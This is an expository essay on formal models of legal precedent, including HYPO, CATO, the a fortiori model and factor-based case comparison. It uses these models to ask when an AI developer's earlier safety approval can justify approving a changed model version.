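# Formal models of legal precedent as a test of relevant similarity in safety reviews

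## Precedent in courts and in safety reviews

A safety review is a decision about whether a system may go into use. The reviewer may work for a regulator or for the company that built the system. Often the system is a changed version of one that was already approved, and its maker argues that the old approval still covers it. If so, the reviewer can skip much of the testing, but a reviewer who wrongly accepts the argument lets a system into use based on tests of a different one. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when someone cites a precedent, an earlier decided case, to support a decision in a new one. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have used programs and logical models to try to state exactly when a past case controls a new one and which differences allow a judge to depart from it. This research was about judges, but a reviewer of a changed system faces much the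 same question.

AI developers face this problem with nearly every release. In July 2026 Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Much of the risk assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Opus 5 with models the company had already assessed. Anthropic already treated Sonnet 4.6 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic gave it the matching protections. A higher threshold concerns novel weapons. Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos 5 below that threshold and judged Opus 5 weaker in this area, so it put Opus 5 below the threshold too. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests of these risks, leaving out the sessions in which experts probe a model for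 dangerous help and the trials that measure how much a model helps human participants.

On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and in places slightly better, scoring 0.59 against 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images. Anthropic put more weight on how the two models handled long, open-ended work. In one small experiment, a model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind one target but not a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one try and nothing in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic had to judge that getting stuck is a relevant difference and that a few hundredths on a virology test is not. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the carry-over provided someone had confirmed that Opus 5's half price and somewhat higher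 speed don't change the answer. That condition seems fair, since a cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money.

OpenAI has made a similar but briefer argument. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

In many industries an argument of this kind belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Developers should keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and too often write only a justification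 for the day of release. They argue that a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing the final tests is only part of the argument. If they are right, a good test result for the new version isn't enough to renew the old argument, and somebody also has to check which of the old design decisions still hold.

An appeal to precedent can also be one step in a larger safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. (Misalignment is a model's pursuit of ends its makers did not intend.) The earlier models serve as precedent systems, meaning earlier systems whose approval or refusal someone cites for a new one.

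### Following, distinguishing and overruling

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court that meets a binding precedent must either follow it or distinguish it. A court distinguishes a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between the two cases and declining to follow it. The precedent stays in force for later cases. A court that overrules an earlier decision rejects it as wrong, and the decision no longer binds later courts. Any court may distinguish a precedent, even one set by a much higher court, but a lower court may not overrule a higher one.

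In the common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States and a number of other countries, a court must follow or distinguish a binding precedent even if it believes the decision was mistaken. This is how a binding precedent differs from good evidence. A reviewer who carries over an old approval because the tests behind it were thorough is treating it as evidence, and can drop it if the tests come to look doubtful. Carrying it over despite such doubts would mean treating it as binding. It is far from obvious whether a safety approval should ever be binding in this way.

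The reason a court gives for an outcome can also cover more cases than the one it decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a trustee who wrongly hands over trust property to someone who pays nothing for it and suspects nothing. The court orders the recipient to return the property, and its reason might be that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must return it. That reason also covers a later recipient who paid nothing but has since put the property up as security for a loan. A court that thinks the loan makes a difference will have to distinguish the earlier case.

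It is often unclear from a judgment how broadly the reason applies. When a court held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, the decision could have been about beverages, consumables, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. The outcome is the same on each reading. A safety approval is unclear in the same way if the reviewer wrote down "approved" but not why.

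A line of American cases on the president's power to dismiss officials contains all three moves. In 1926, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without asking the Senate. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it upheld a law under which presidents could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause. The Court distinguished *Myers* on the ground that a postmaster is an executive officer, while the commission's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court. It followed *Humphrey's* in 1958, as Ballotpedia records, but from 2010 onward grew steadily less willing to apply it. In 2020 it declined to extend *Humphrey's* to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, pointing out that the bureau had a single director instead of a multimember board, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power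 over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The case that ended *Humphrey's* also concerned the FTC. President Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without giving a cause. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with Slaughter and called *Humphrey's* "controlling and directly on point", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority weighed the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its fit with other cases, the workability of its rule, and how far people had relied on it. The official summary of the opinion uses the phrase "a result in search of a rationale" for a precedent whose outcome still stands after its original reasoning no longer does.

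The comparison is useful to a safety reviewer because the commission was nominally the same body in both cases. In 1935 the Court had described it as exercising no part of the executive power. By 2025 it was enforcing some 80 statutes and could sue in federal court. The appeals court thought the precedent still fit, partly because the Supreme Court had known about those powers for decades and left *Humphrey's* standing. The Supreme Court treated the powers as decisive, and doubted that the old description had been accurate even in 1935. The two courts did not disagree purely about similarity, since the appeals court had no authority to overrule *Humphrey's*. Still, the commission's unchanged name did very little to establish whether the precedent applied, and a shared name is probably even weaker evidence of similarity between versions of a language model.

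Something like overruling happens in safety reviews too. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low", relying on the fact that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had that rating and Opus 5 looked no worse. In its August risk report, the company instead rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Anthropic explained in the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. When a company revises an assessment like this, reviewers need to recheck the later assessments that relied on it, which they can do only if someone recorded which assessments relied on which.

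### A rule that a later decision-maker may narrow

Even though no two cases are identical, a judge can't always distinguish a precedent they dislike by writing some difference into the rule as an exception, and so decide as if the precedent did not exist. The philosopher John Horty uses a household example to show why.

In an example from Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), Jack and Jo have two children and have agreed to treat each other's decisions about them as precedents. One night Emma, who is nine, asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or done his homework. Jack says no because of the homework. Max objects that Jo's decision allows children of nine or older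 to stay up.

If rules had no exceptions, Max would be allowed to stay up. But Jack can distinguish the two cases, because Emma had done her homework and Max has not. The household rule is now that children aged nine or older can stay up unless they have not done their homework. Emma could still stay up to watch TV under this narrower rule, so Jack has not overturned Jo's decision.

Suppose Jack had picked on dinner instead. A rule that children of nine or older can stay up if they have finished their dinner would also keep Max away from the TV. But Emma hadn't finished her dinner. Under this rule Jo should have sent her to bed, so Jack would no longer be distinguishing Jo's decision, he would be contradicting it. Nor can he replace the rule with "girls can stay up", which would let in a seven-year-old girl whom Jo's rule never covered. Jack may add restrictions to Jo's rule, and only restrictions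 that leave Emma in front of the TV. That is a real constraint, even though Jack gets to choose the restriction. (Why the limits should fall exactly there is a harder question, and one that the reason model, in which later decisions must agree with the ranking of reasons set by earlier ones, tries to answer.)

The problem in the unfinished dinner example can also arise in safety reviews. Suppose a reviewer approved a model known to give in to a certain kind of manipulation, and the next version has the same weakness to the same degree. A later reviewer who wants to refuse the new version can't cite the weakness to distinguish it from the old one. The reviewer can look for some other difference or say openly that the first approval was a mistake.

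### Factors and case bases

Comparing cases by program or by proof requires a way to write them down. The usual way in AI and law goes back to HYPO and CATO, two programs that generate arguments about American trade-secret disputes, in which the plaintiff claims that the defendant misused the plaintiff's business secret. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* uses six factors from CATO in a small running example. A factor is a kind of fact that is either present or absent in a case and always favors the same side.

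Three of the six favor the plaintiff: the defendant deceived the plaintiff to get the secret, the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees to get it, and the plaintiff took security measures to protect it. The other three favor the defendant: the information is available elsewhere, the product is reverse-engineerable (an outsider could work out the secret by taking the product apart), and the plaintiff voluntarily disclosed the secret to outsiders.

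A fact situation is any selection of these factors. A decided case is a fact situation with an outcome, and a case base is a collection of decided cases. Prakken's case base contains two cases, c1 and c2. F1 is the new case, which is still to be decided.

| Factor | Favors | c1: plaintiff won | c2: defendant won | F1: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Plaintiff | present | | |
| Bribed | Plaintiff | | present | present |
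| Security measures | Plaintiff | present | | present |
| Obtainable elsewhere | Defendant | present | present | |
| Reverse-engineerable | Defendant | | | present |
| Disclosed | Defendant | present | present | present |

Both sides in F1 can cite a precedent. The plaintiff can cite c1, where the owner of the secret had also taken security measures and disclosed the secret to outsiders, and won. The defendant will answer that the winner in c1 had been deceived, which did not happen in F1, and that nobody in c1 could have reverse-engineered the product. The defendant can cite c2, which also involved a bribe and a disclosure, and which the defendant won. The plaintiff will answer that c2 involved no security measures and that the secret in c2 could be obtained elsewhere.

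A difference between a new case and a precedent is relevant if it makes the new case weaker for the precedent's outcome. Other differences don't help the side that wants to escape the precedent. For example, the information was obtainable elsewhere in c1 but not in F1, which makes F1 stronger for the plaintiff, so the defendant gains nothing by mentioning it. The a fortiori model, in which a precedent binds only cases at least as strong for its outcome, builds on this idea.

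Safety reviewers sometimes reason in nearly this form already. In September 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below the novel-weapons threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below it (*System Card*, 2026). Reviewers could list those weaknesses as factors and check each new version against them.

The table depends on a good deal of judgment, though. Whoever drew up the six factors decided in advance that nothing else about the parties or their products would matter. Somebody then had to read each dispute and decide whether a locked filing cabinet counts as security measures. The table also treats bribery and deception as unrelated facts, while a judge might well see them as two forms of the same misconduct and think F1 very close to c1. In court, opposing lawyers argue these points and a judge settles them. For Opus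 5, Anthropic chose the earlier models to compare it with, ran most of the tests, and decided what the results meant. Some safety regulators already have rules for when a maker may rely on an approved predecessor, and those rules, like the courts, have to settle which differences between two cases count and who decides that.

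## How HYPO and CATO cite and distinguish cases

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. A lawyer with a new trade-secret dispute could describe the facts to the program and get back the best past cases for each side, along with the objections the other side would raise to them. HYPO doesn't decide who should win. It has rules for comparing the strength of arguments, but Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, calls them too weak to determine a winner and doubts that any rules could.

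### From the facts to the best cases

The user enters the facts by filling in forms about the parties, their products, their employees, and any agreements or disclosures. HYPO then checks which of its 13 dimensions apply. A dimension is a feature that comes in degrees, though 10 of the 13 have only one or two possible values, according to the list in Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*.

Each dimension has conditions for when it applies, one key fact that places a case along it, and a direction in which a change in that fact helps the plaintiff. For secrets disclosed to outsiders, the key fact is the number of people told, and a larger number is worse for the plaintiff. If only the key fact is missing, HYPO records the dimension as a near miss. For example, if a company told outsiders its secret and nobody has mentioned a promise of confidentiality, the dimension for restricted disclosures is a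 near miss.

Next, the program searches its case base of 30 real and invented cases and retrieves every case that has at least one dimension in common with the new case, counting near misses. It ranks these cases by how "on point" they are. Let N be the set of features of the new case, and let A and B be the sets of features of two past cases. The case with features A is more on point than the case with features B if

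B ∩ N ⊊ A ∩ N

One past case is more on point than another if it shares with the new case every feature that the other shares with it, and at least one more. If each past case shares a feature with the new case that the other doesn't, neither is more on point.

This ordering produces a claim lattice, a branching diagram with the new case at the root. The cases next to the root share the most with the new case. Cases one step further out on a branch share only part of what the previous cases share with it. HYPO searches each branch outward from the root and picks the nearest cases that a side can use.

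HYPO keeps some of a side's winning cases in reserve as counterexamples instead of opening with them. In *Pressure Science v. Kramer*, the defendant won even though access to the plaintiff's information had given it a head start. A head start normally counts against a defendant, so it would be odd for another defendant to cite its own head start as a reason to win. But the case is an excellent reply to a plaintiff who argues that a head start is enough to prove misuse.

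### A three-step argument

In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) ran HYPO on the facts of a real dispute, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of using its secrets in a competing product. Crown had revealed those secrets to seven outsiders.

HYPO opens for Kawneer by citing two cases, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which the plaintiff had told outsiders its secrets and the defendant won. It then responds for Crown that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, while Crown told only seven. It also cites a third case for Crown, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff had told 6,000 outsiders and still won. Finally, HYPO argues for Kawneer that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not. The exchange could in theory go on, but Ashley says lawyers rarely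 go beyond three steps. The court in the real case also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

The rebuttal depends on a single fact, so HYPO changes it and runs the argument again. If all seven outsiders had promised to keep Crown's secrets, *Data General* would share both the disclosure and the promise with the new case, while *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* would share only the disclosure. Crown would then have the most on-point case, so its lawyer should find out what those seven people agreed to.

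The program is named after these hypotheticals. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) presents them as a way to test an argument's strengths and weaknesses. HYPO can add or remove a feature, or move a case along a dimension. If Crown had told 150 people its secret, its lawyer could no longer point out that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* told more, but could still cite *Data General*. Above 6,000, *Data General* would no longer help either. HYPO can even raise the number to ten million, because nothing in it represents the common-sense point that a secret known to ten thousand people is hardly a secret.

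Judges use hypotheticals in the same way. When film studios sued Sony over its video recorders, their lawyer told the Supreme Court that Sony was liable if it knew that customers would copy protected programs. A justice asked whether it would matter if the owners of 10 percent of programs, or even 50 percent, had no objection to copying. The lawyer kept to his position. Another question was whether Xerox would be liable if it knew that some people were making illegal copies on its machines. "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes," the lawyer replied, and the justice called that a rather extreme position.

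A safety reviewer can also test a cited approval this way, by asking whether it would still apply if the new system had ten times as many users or could spend money without checking with anyone. A "no" helps show what the developer thinks the approval was based on. If the developer says yes to every such change, the argument would extend the approval to systems it shouldn't cover.

### The rules for each move

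In HYPO, a side can open its argument with a past case only if the party in the same role won that case. The past case must also involve the same kind of legal claim and share with the new case at least one feature that favors the citing side, and no court may have overruled it.

The opponent can distinguish the cited case by pointing to a feature that favors the opponent and appears only in the new case, or to one that favors the citing side and appears only in the cited case. The opponent can also point to a difference of degree on a shared feature if it makes the new case weaker for the citing side.

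The opponent can also answer with a counterexample, which is a case with the opposite outcome. If it is more on point than the cited case, it "trumps" the citation, as *Data General* did once the seven outsiders had promised secrecy. A counterexample that shares some of the same features without being more on point only overlaps with the cited case, but it shows that courts have decided such cases both ways. Boundary counterexamples are more extreme on a shared dimension and suggest that the feature isn't fatal to a claim. *Data General*, with its 6,000 disclosures, is one. HYPO doesn't issue verdicts, but when only one side has citations that nothing trumps, it reports that side's argument as the stronger one.

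Vincent Aleven and Ashley later built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh to teach law students to argue from cases. CATO replaces the dimensions with 26 factors, each simply present or absent, and its case base is larger, at 148 cases. Prakken summarizes its rules:

- **Citing:** a side may cite a precedent that has the outcome it wants and shares with the new case at least one factor favoring that side.
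- **Distinguishing:** the opponent may point to a factor that only the new case has and that favors the opposite outcome, or to a factor that only the precedent has and that favors the precedent's outcome.
- **Counterexample:** the opponent may cite a precedent with the opposite outcome, under the same rule for citing.

CATO treats disclosure to seven outsiders and disclosure to 6,000 as the same factor. But it adds a way to argue that a difference between cases matters less than it seems, using a hierarchy that groups related factors. Like HYPO, it generates arguments for both sides and leaves the decision to the user.

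For example, in the small case base from the previous section, the plaintiff won c1, which shares the security measures and the disclosure with the new case, F1. The defendant won c2, which shares the bribe and the disclosure with F1. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so both cases are most on point.

The rules let the plaintiff cite c1 because both cases involve security measures, which favor the plaintiff. The defendant distinguishes c1 by pointing to the deception and the reverse-engineerable product, and cites c2 as a counterexample that overlaps with c1 but doesn't trump it. In rebuttal, the plaintiff distinguishes c2 because it involved no security measures. The exchange ends with one untrumped citation on each side.

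Now suppose that nobody in F1 had paid a bribe. The plaintiff has lost a helpful fact, yet by HYPO's standard the plaintiff's argument has become stronger. This is because c2 now shares only the disclosure with F1, while c1 still shares the disclosure and the security measures, so c1 trumps c2. That can't be right, because the defendant in c2 won despite a bribe, and a defendant who paid none should be able to rely on c2 with more confidence.

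The ordering ignores which side a shared feature favors. This is one reason Prakken considers it unsuitable for defining when a precedent controls a new case. A reviewer who ranks approved systems only by their similarity to a new one could make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers approved one of those systems despite a serious hazard. If the new system lacks that hazard, it is less similar to the old one, but the old approval supports it more strongly than if it shared the hazard.

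### Why not use a similarity score?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a basic difficulty with the simpler method of giving each past case a similarity score and citing the one that scores highest. Any two things are alike in some respect, and if every property counts, any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. Goodman gave the example of luggage at an airport, where a bystander might group the bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. In the same way, calling a new model similar to an approved one conveys very little until somebody specifies the respects that matter.

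Ashley partly justifies HYPO's list of dimensions by tying each one to at least one case in which a court called the feature important and decided because of it or in spite of it. Nobody then has to defend the list from first principles. But a feature that no earlier decision-maker thought about won't be on the list, and with AI systems the new abilities may be exactly what a reviewer should worry about.

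Even after people agree on the features, somebody has to combine them. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a well-known formula in *Features of Similarity* (1977). If A and B are now the feature sets of any two things a and b, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights. Common features raise the score, and features that only one of the two things has lower it. Tversky wanted to explain how people judge similarity, including why most prefer to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. The formula allows this if α and β differ. It would be a poor way to choose precedents, though Tversky didn't propose it for that purpose.

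Suppose a plaintiff with a unique product and security measures won despite having disclosed the secret in negotiations. Two new cases share these three factors, and each has one more. The defendant in one also bribed an employee, and the plaintiff in the other also waived confidentiality. If f counts features, θ is 1, and α and β are both ½, each new case scores 3 − ½ = 2.5 against the precedent. But the bribe makes the plaintiff's position stronger than it was in the precedent, while the waiver could easily destroy it. If the cases had twenty factors in common instead of three, the waiver would lower the score by only half a point, to 19.5.

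Giving important features more weight doesn't solve this. A heavily weighted waiver would lower the score, but so would a heavily weighted bribe, which ought to help. The score measures how far apart two cases are without showing which side each difference favors. HYPO's ordering also leaves this out, as F1 without the bribe shows. However, HYPO then lists the distinctions and whom each one helps, so a reader can catch the problem, which they couldn't do from a score alone.

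Ashley objects to scores because the importance of a feature depends on what else is in the case, so any fixed set of weights will sometimes be wrong. When HYPO analyzes *Structural Dynamics v. Engineering Mechanics*, it finds that *Analogic*, a past case the plaintiff won, shares two dimensions with it, and *Amoco*, which the defendant won, shares three. A simple count would give the defendant the better precedent. But *Analogic* shares at least one dimension with the current case that *Amoco* doesn't, so HYPO puts them on separate branches and each side can cite the one that favors it. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) describes this policy as putting off any weighting of competing factors for as long as possible.

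There was also a practical reason. As Bench-Capon points out, statistical methods for separating the plaintiff's cases from the defendant's would have needed hundreds or thousands of examples, and HYPO had about thirty. Safety reviewers are likely to be in a similar position, because even a prolific AI developer has relatively few past releases to cite.

If features aren't weighed, many cases end up unranked. When the list of features is long, almost any two past cases will each share something with the new one that the other doesn't. The lattice then has many branches and gives little guidance about which case to prefer. This is fine for a lawyer who has to prepare for every argument, but a reviewer who has to approve or refuse a system by a deadline still has to weigh the features.

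### Questions to ask of any citation

In *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning*, Wyner and Bench-Capon break this kind of reasoning into six argument schemes. An argument scheme is a standard pattern of argument, with premises that support a conclusion and exceptions that would defeat it.

In the main scheme, roughly, the two cases share some factors that favor the plaintiff and others that favor the defendant. The plaintiff's shared factors outweighed the defendant's in the precedent, so the plaintiff should win the new case unless it is weaker. A supporting scheme infers that the plaintiff's factors outweighed the defendant's because the plaintiff won the precedent, unless the precedent was stronger. Two more schemes spell out these exceptions, and the remaining two let the plaintiff add that the new case is stronger than the precedent in some respect.

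*A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) uses a real pair of cases as an example. Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and told a Jack Daniel's sales representative about it. About a year later the company was developing a national promotion for the drink, and Mason sued. He could cite *Bryce v. Gladstone*, in which a software company had presented its method for designing information systems to a potential customer. The customer then produced a manual that duplicated the method, and the software company won.

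Wyner and Bench-Capon list premises and exceptions, but these turn easily into questions that a critic can ask.

| Question | Answer when Mason cites *Bryce* |
|---|---|
| Is the precedent still in force, and does it apply here? | The schemes assume so |
| Which factors do the cases share, and whom do they favor? | Security measures and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential favor Mason; disclosure in negotiations favors Jack Daniel's |
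| Did the precedent have the outcome that the citing side wants? | Yes |
| Did the precedent have a strength that the new case lacks? | Yes: the customer had agreed not to disclose the information, and the two products were identical |
| Does the new case have a weakness that the precedent lacked? | Yes: an outsider could work out the recipe from the drink |
| Does anything else make up for these differences? | Arguable: Mason's drink was unique, but that is not an obvious substitute for an agreement |
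| Did a similar case come out the other way? | The critic would have to search for one |

The jury found for Mason but awarded only a dollar in damages. The table shows what the argument would be about, but nobody could have predicted that outcome from it.

CATO treats a strength missing from the new case and a weakness added to it as the same kind of distinction, but Wyner and Bench-Capon show that they weaken the citation in different ways. *Bryce* involved an agreement not to disclose, and perhaps the plaintiff won because of it. If so, *Bryce* never established that security measures and the defendant's knowledge are enough to outweigh a disclosure in negotiations. Mason's recipe could be reverse-engineered, which casts no such doubt on what *Bryce* established but may mean that security measures and the defendant's knowledge are not enough for Mason to win.

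A safety reviewer would investigate these two problems in different places. If a person had to confirm every purchase the approved system made, but the new system buys things by itself, the reviewer should check the records of the old approval to see whether it depended on that safeguard. If instead the new system keeps the safeguard but can also write and run code, the old records probably won't help much, and the reviewer will have to test the new system.

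Counterexamples also come in two kinds. A case that shares the same factors with the new case as the precedent does, but has the opposite outcome, contradicts the lesson that the plaintiff drew from the precedent. A case that shares different factors with the new one supports a rival conclusion without contradicting that lesson. The plaintiff in F1 cites c1 for its security measures, so c2 is a counterexample of the second, milder kind because the factor it shares with F1 is the bribe.

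Wyner and Bench-Capon explicitly assume that the precedent is usable and that related factors are equally strong when one is substituted for another. A reviewer can't safely assume either. For example, anyone who kept citing Anthropic's July rating of Claude Opus 5's alignment risk after the company revised that rating in August would have failed the first question in the table.

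## When a precedent forces the same outcome

HYPO and CATO show a judge the best cases for each side, but the judge still has to choose between them. Sometimes a precedent forces the outcome. Suppose a judge granted bail to a defendant who had strong ties to the community and was unlikely to reoffend, but had no history of appearing for trial. If the next defendant is the same except that they have always appeared, the judge can hardly refuse them bail. This is *a fortiori* reasoning, in which the earlier outcome applies "with even stronger reason" to the new case. The example comes from *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025), a thesis about the model that turns this reasoning into a definition. Roth and Horty each stated the principle formally in the early 2000s.

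In the a fortiori model, a precedent forces its outcome in a new case if the new case has every factor that favored that outcome in the precedent and adds none against it.

To write this in symbols, let c be the precedent and let f be the new case with the outcome a judge is considering for it. The set pro(c) contains the factors in c that favor c's outcome, and con(c) contains those that favor the other side. The sets pro(f) and con(f) do the same for f. If c and f have the same outcome, c forces that outcome when

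pro(c) ⊆ pro(f) and con(f) ⊆ con(c)

A precedent forces the same outcome when everything that helped the winning side in the precedent also helps that side in the new case, and everything that hurts that side in the new case was already present in the precedent, which that side won anyway.

Once a judge has decided that one set of factors outweighs another, adding to the first set or taking away from the second shouldn't change the result. The model therefore works without numerical weights. As van Woerkom explains, nobody has put numbers on the factors, so without a judge's decision it is hard to say whether two factors for the plaintiff outweigh three for the defendant.

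In the trade-secret example, precedent c1 forces a win for any plaintiff who shows both deception and security measures, provided that the plaintiff's only weaknesses, if any, are disclosure of the information and its availability elsewhere. Precedent c2 forces a win for the defendant whenever both of those weaknesses are present and the plaintiff has nothing in their favor except, at most, a bribe.

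### Which differences count

Prakken approaches the same rule from the other end, by listing the differences that would justify not following a precedent. If c and f have the same outcome, the set of relevant differences is

D(c, f) = (pro(c) − pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) − con(c))

The minus sign removes from the first set anything that is also in the second. The two halves are the two kinds of distinction that CATO allows, namely strengths missing from the new case and weaknesses added to it.

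A judge who is thinking of deciding for the plaintiff also has to deal with precedents that the defendant won. For opposite outcomes, the definition is

D(c, f) = (pro(f) − con(c)) ∪ (pro(c) − con(f))

This formula still picks out the facts that make the new case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. It looks different because the plaintiff wins f and lost c, so the factors that favor the plaintiff are now in pro(f) and con(c).

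Here is the comparison for F1, the undecided case.

| Factor | F1 compared with c1 (plaintiff won) | F1 compared with c2 (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Only in c1: **counts** | In neither |
| Bribed | Only in F1: helps the plaintiff, so doesn't count | In both |
| Security measures | In both | Only in F1: **counts** |
| Obtainable elsewhere | Only in c1: its absence helps the plaintiff, so doesn't count | Only in c2: **counts** |
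| Reverse-engineerable | Only in F1: **counts** | Only in F1: helps the defendant, so doesn't count |
| Disclosed | In both | In both |

If f is F1 decided for the plaintiff, then

D(c1, f) = {deceived, reverse-engineerable}

D(c2, f) = {security measures, obtainable elsewhere}

F1 differs from c1 in four respects, but only two of them count.

Prakken proves that a case base forces an outcome exactly when it contains a precedent with that outcome and an empty set of relevant differences. For the a fortiori model the proof is short. Taking set B away from set A leaves nothing exactly when everything in A is also in B. So the first half of D(c, f) is empty exactly when pro(c) ⊆ pro(f), and the second half is empty exactly when con(f) ⊆ con(c). Those are the two conditions for forcing the outcome. (The same test works in the reason model if the case base is consistent, but the proof takes more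 steps.)

Neither set is empty for F1, so neither precedent forces an outcome and the judge may decide for either side. The sets also show how far each precedent is from controlling F1. c1 would control F1 only if the defendant had deceived the plaintiff and the product were impossible to reverse-engineer.

When two precedents came out opposite ways, the judge can't choose between them by checking whether all the differences from one also appear on the other's list. A factor favoring the plaintiff counts as a difference from c1 only if F1 lacks it, and as a difference from c2 only if F1 has it, so no factor can appear on both lists. Prakken proves this in general. The judge could compare the lists by length, but that would give every factor the same weight.

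The a fortiori model also avoids the problem with HYPO's ordering of cases, which ranks c1 above c2 when the bribe is removed from F1. Removing the bribe changes neither set of relevant differences, because c1 never depended on a bribe and the lack of one only helps the defendant.

### A cautious model

Six factors can combine in 64 ways. The first precedent forces an outcome in eight of these and the second in four, which leaves 52 for the judge to decide. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives such cases a third value, "?", meaning either outcome would be consistent with the precedents.

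One relevant difference is enough to put a case among the 52. Suppose the defendant deceived the plaintiff and also bribed an employee, and the other facts are the same as in c1 except that the plaintiff took no security measures. A judge might think that the bribe more than makes up for the missing measures. The model doesn't allow one factor to substitute for another, because nothing in c1 shows how a bribe compares with security measures. This restriction is reasonable if the aim is to find out what earlier decisions require. Van Woerkom describes the model as a standard for whoever weighs the factors, not as a method for weighing them.

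When a past approval doesn't force the approval of a new system, the safety reviewer can't rely on that approval alone and has to judge the differences between the two systems. The lack of a binding precedent is not itself a reason to refuse the new system. The same limit applies to past refusals. If a new system is slightly better than a refused one in a single respect, the model doesn't require the reviewer to refuse it, even if any sensible reviewer would.

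The model can also force an outcome that it shouldn't, because it assumes that a factor favors the same side whatever else is in the case. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, borrow an example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together might be a reason to go. Safety features can interact similarly. Suppose reviewers count two features in favor of approval: a filter that screens users' requests, and encryption that keeps those requests private even from the operator. They have already approved a system with only the filter. Under the model, a new version with both features has an even stronger case for approval, although the encryption may stop the filter from reading the requests. Reviewers could add a factor for the combination, but only if someone notices the problem.

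More precedents will settle more cases, and a new precedent never undoes an outcome that an older one forces. But van Woerkom and colleagues show that when features come in degrees, there may be no finite collection of precedents that settles every possible case.

### Absent or unknown

The model described so far has a dangerous gap when facts are missing. Suppose the defendant deceived a plaintiff who had taken security measures, and the file has no information on whether the product can be reverse-engineered. If the clerk leaves that box blank and the program treats a blank as "no", c1 forces a win for the plaintiff. But if an engineer later takes the product apart and works out the secret, c1 no longer controls the case.

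One possible remedy is to turn absences into factors, so that a lack of security measures would count for the defendant. Horty suggests deciding this separately for each factor. Rissland and Ashley would add such a factor only if judges in some case had treated the absence as favoring the other side. Prakken shows that adding these factors doesn't change which outcomes the precedents force in the a fortiori model. If the plaintiff in a precedent took security measures and the new plaintiff didn't, that is already a relevant difference, and the extra factor only repeats it. The two-valued model still can't distinguish a case with no disclosures from a case in which nobody knows whether there were any.

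Van Woerkom instead lets each factor be true, false or unknown. A precedent then forces its outcome if the new case meets two conditions:

- Every supporting factor known to be present in the precedent is known to be present in the new case.
- Every opposing factor known to be absent from the precedent is known to be absent from the new case.

The file with the blank box now fails the second condition, provided the judge in c1 knew that the product could not be reverse-engineered. Before anyone can rely on c1, someone has to find out whether the product in the new case can be reverse-engineered.

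Van Woerkom proves that this rule gives the same answers as the two-valued model if we treat unknown factors in both the precedent and the new case as absent when they support the outcome and as present when they oppose it.

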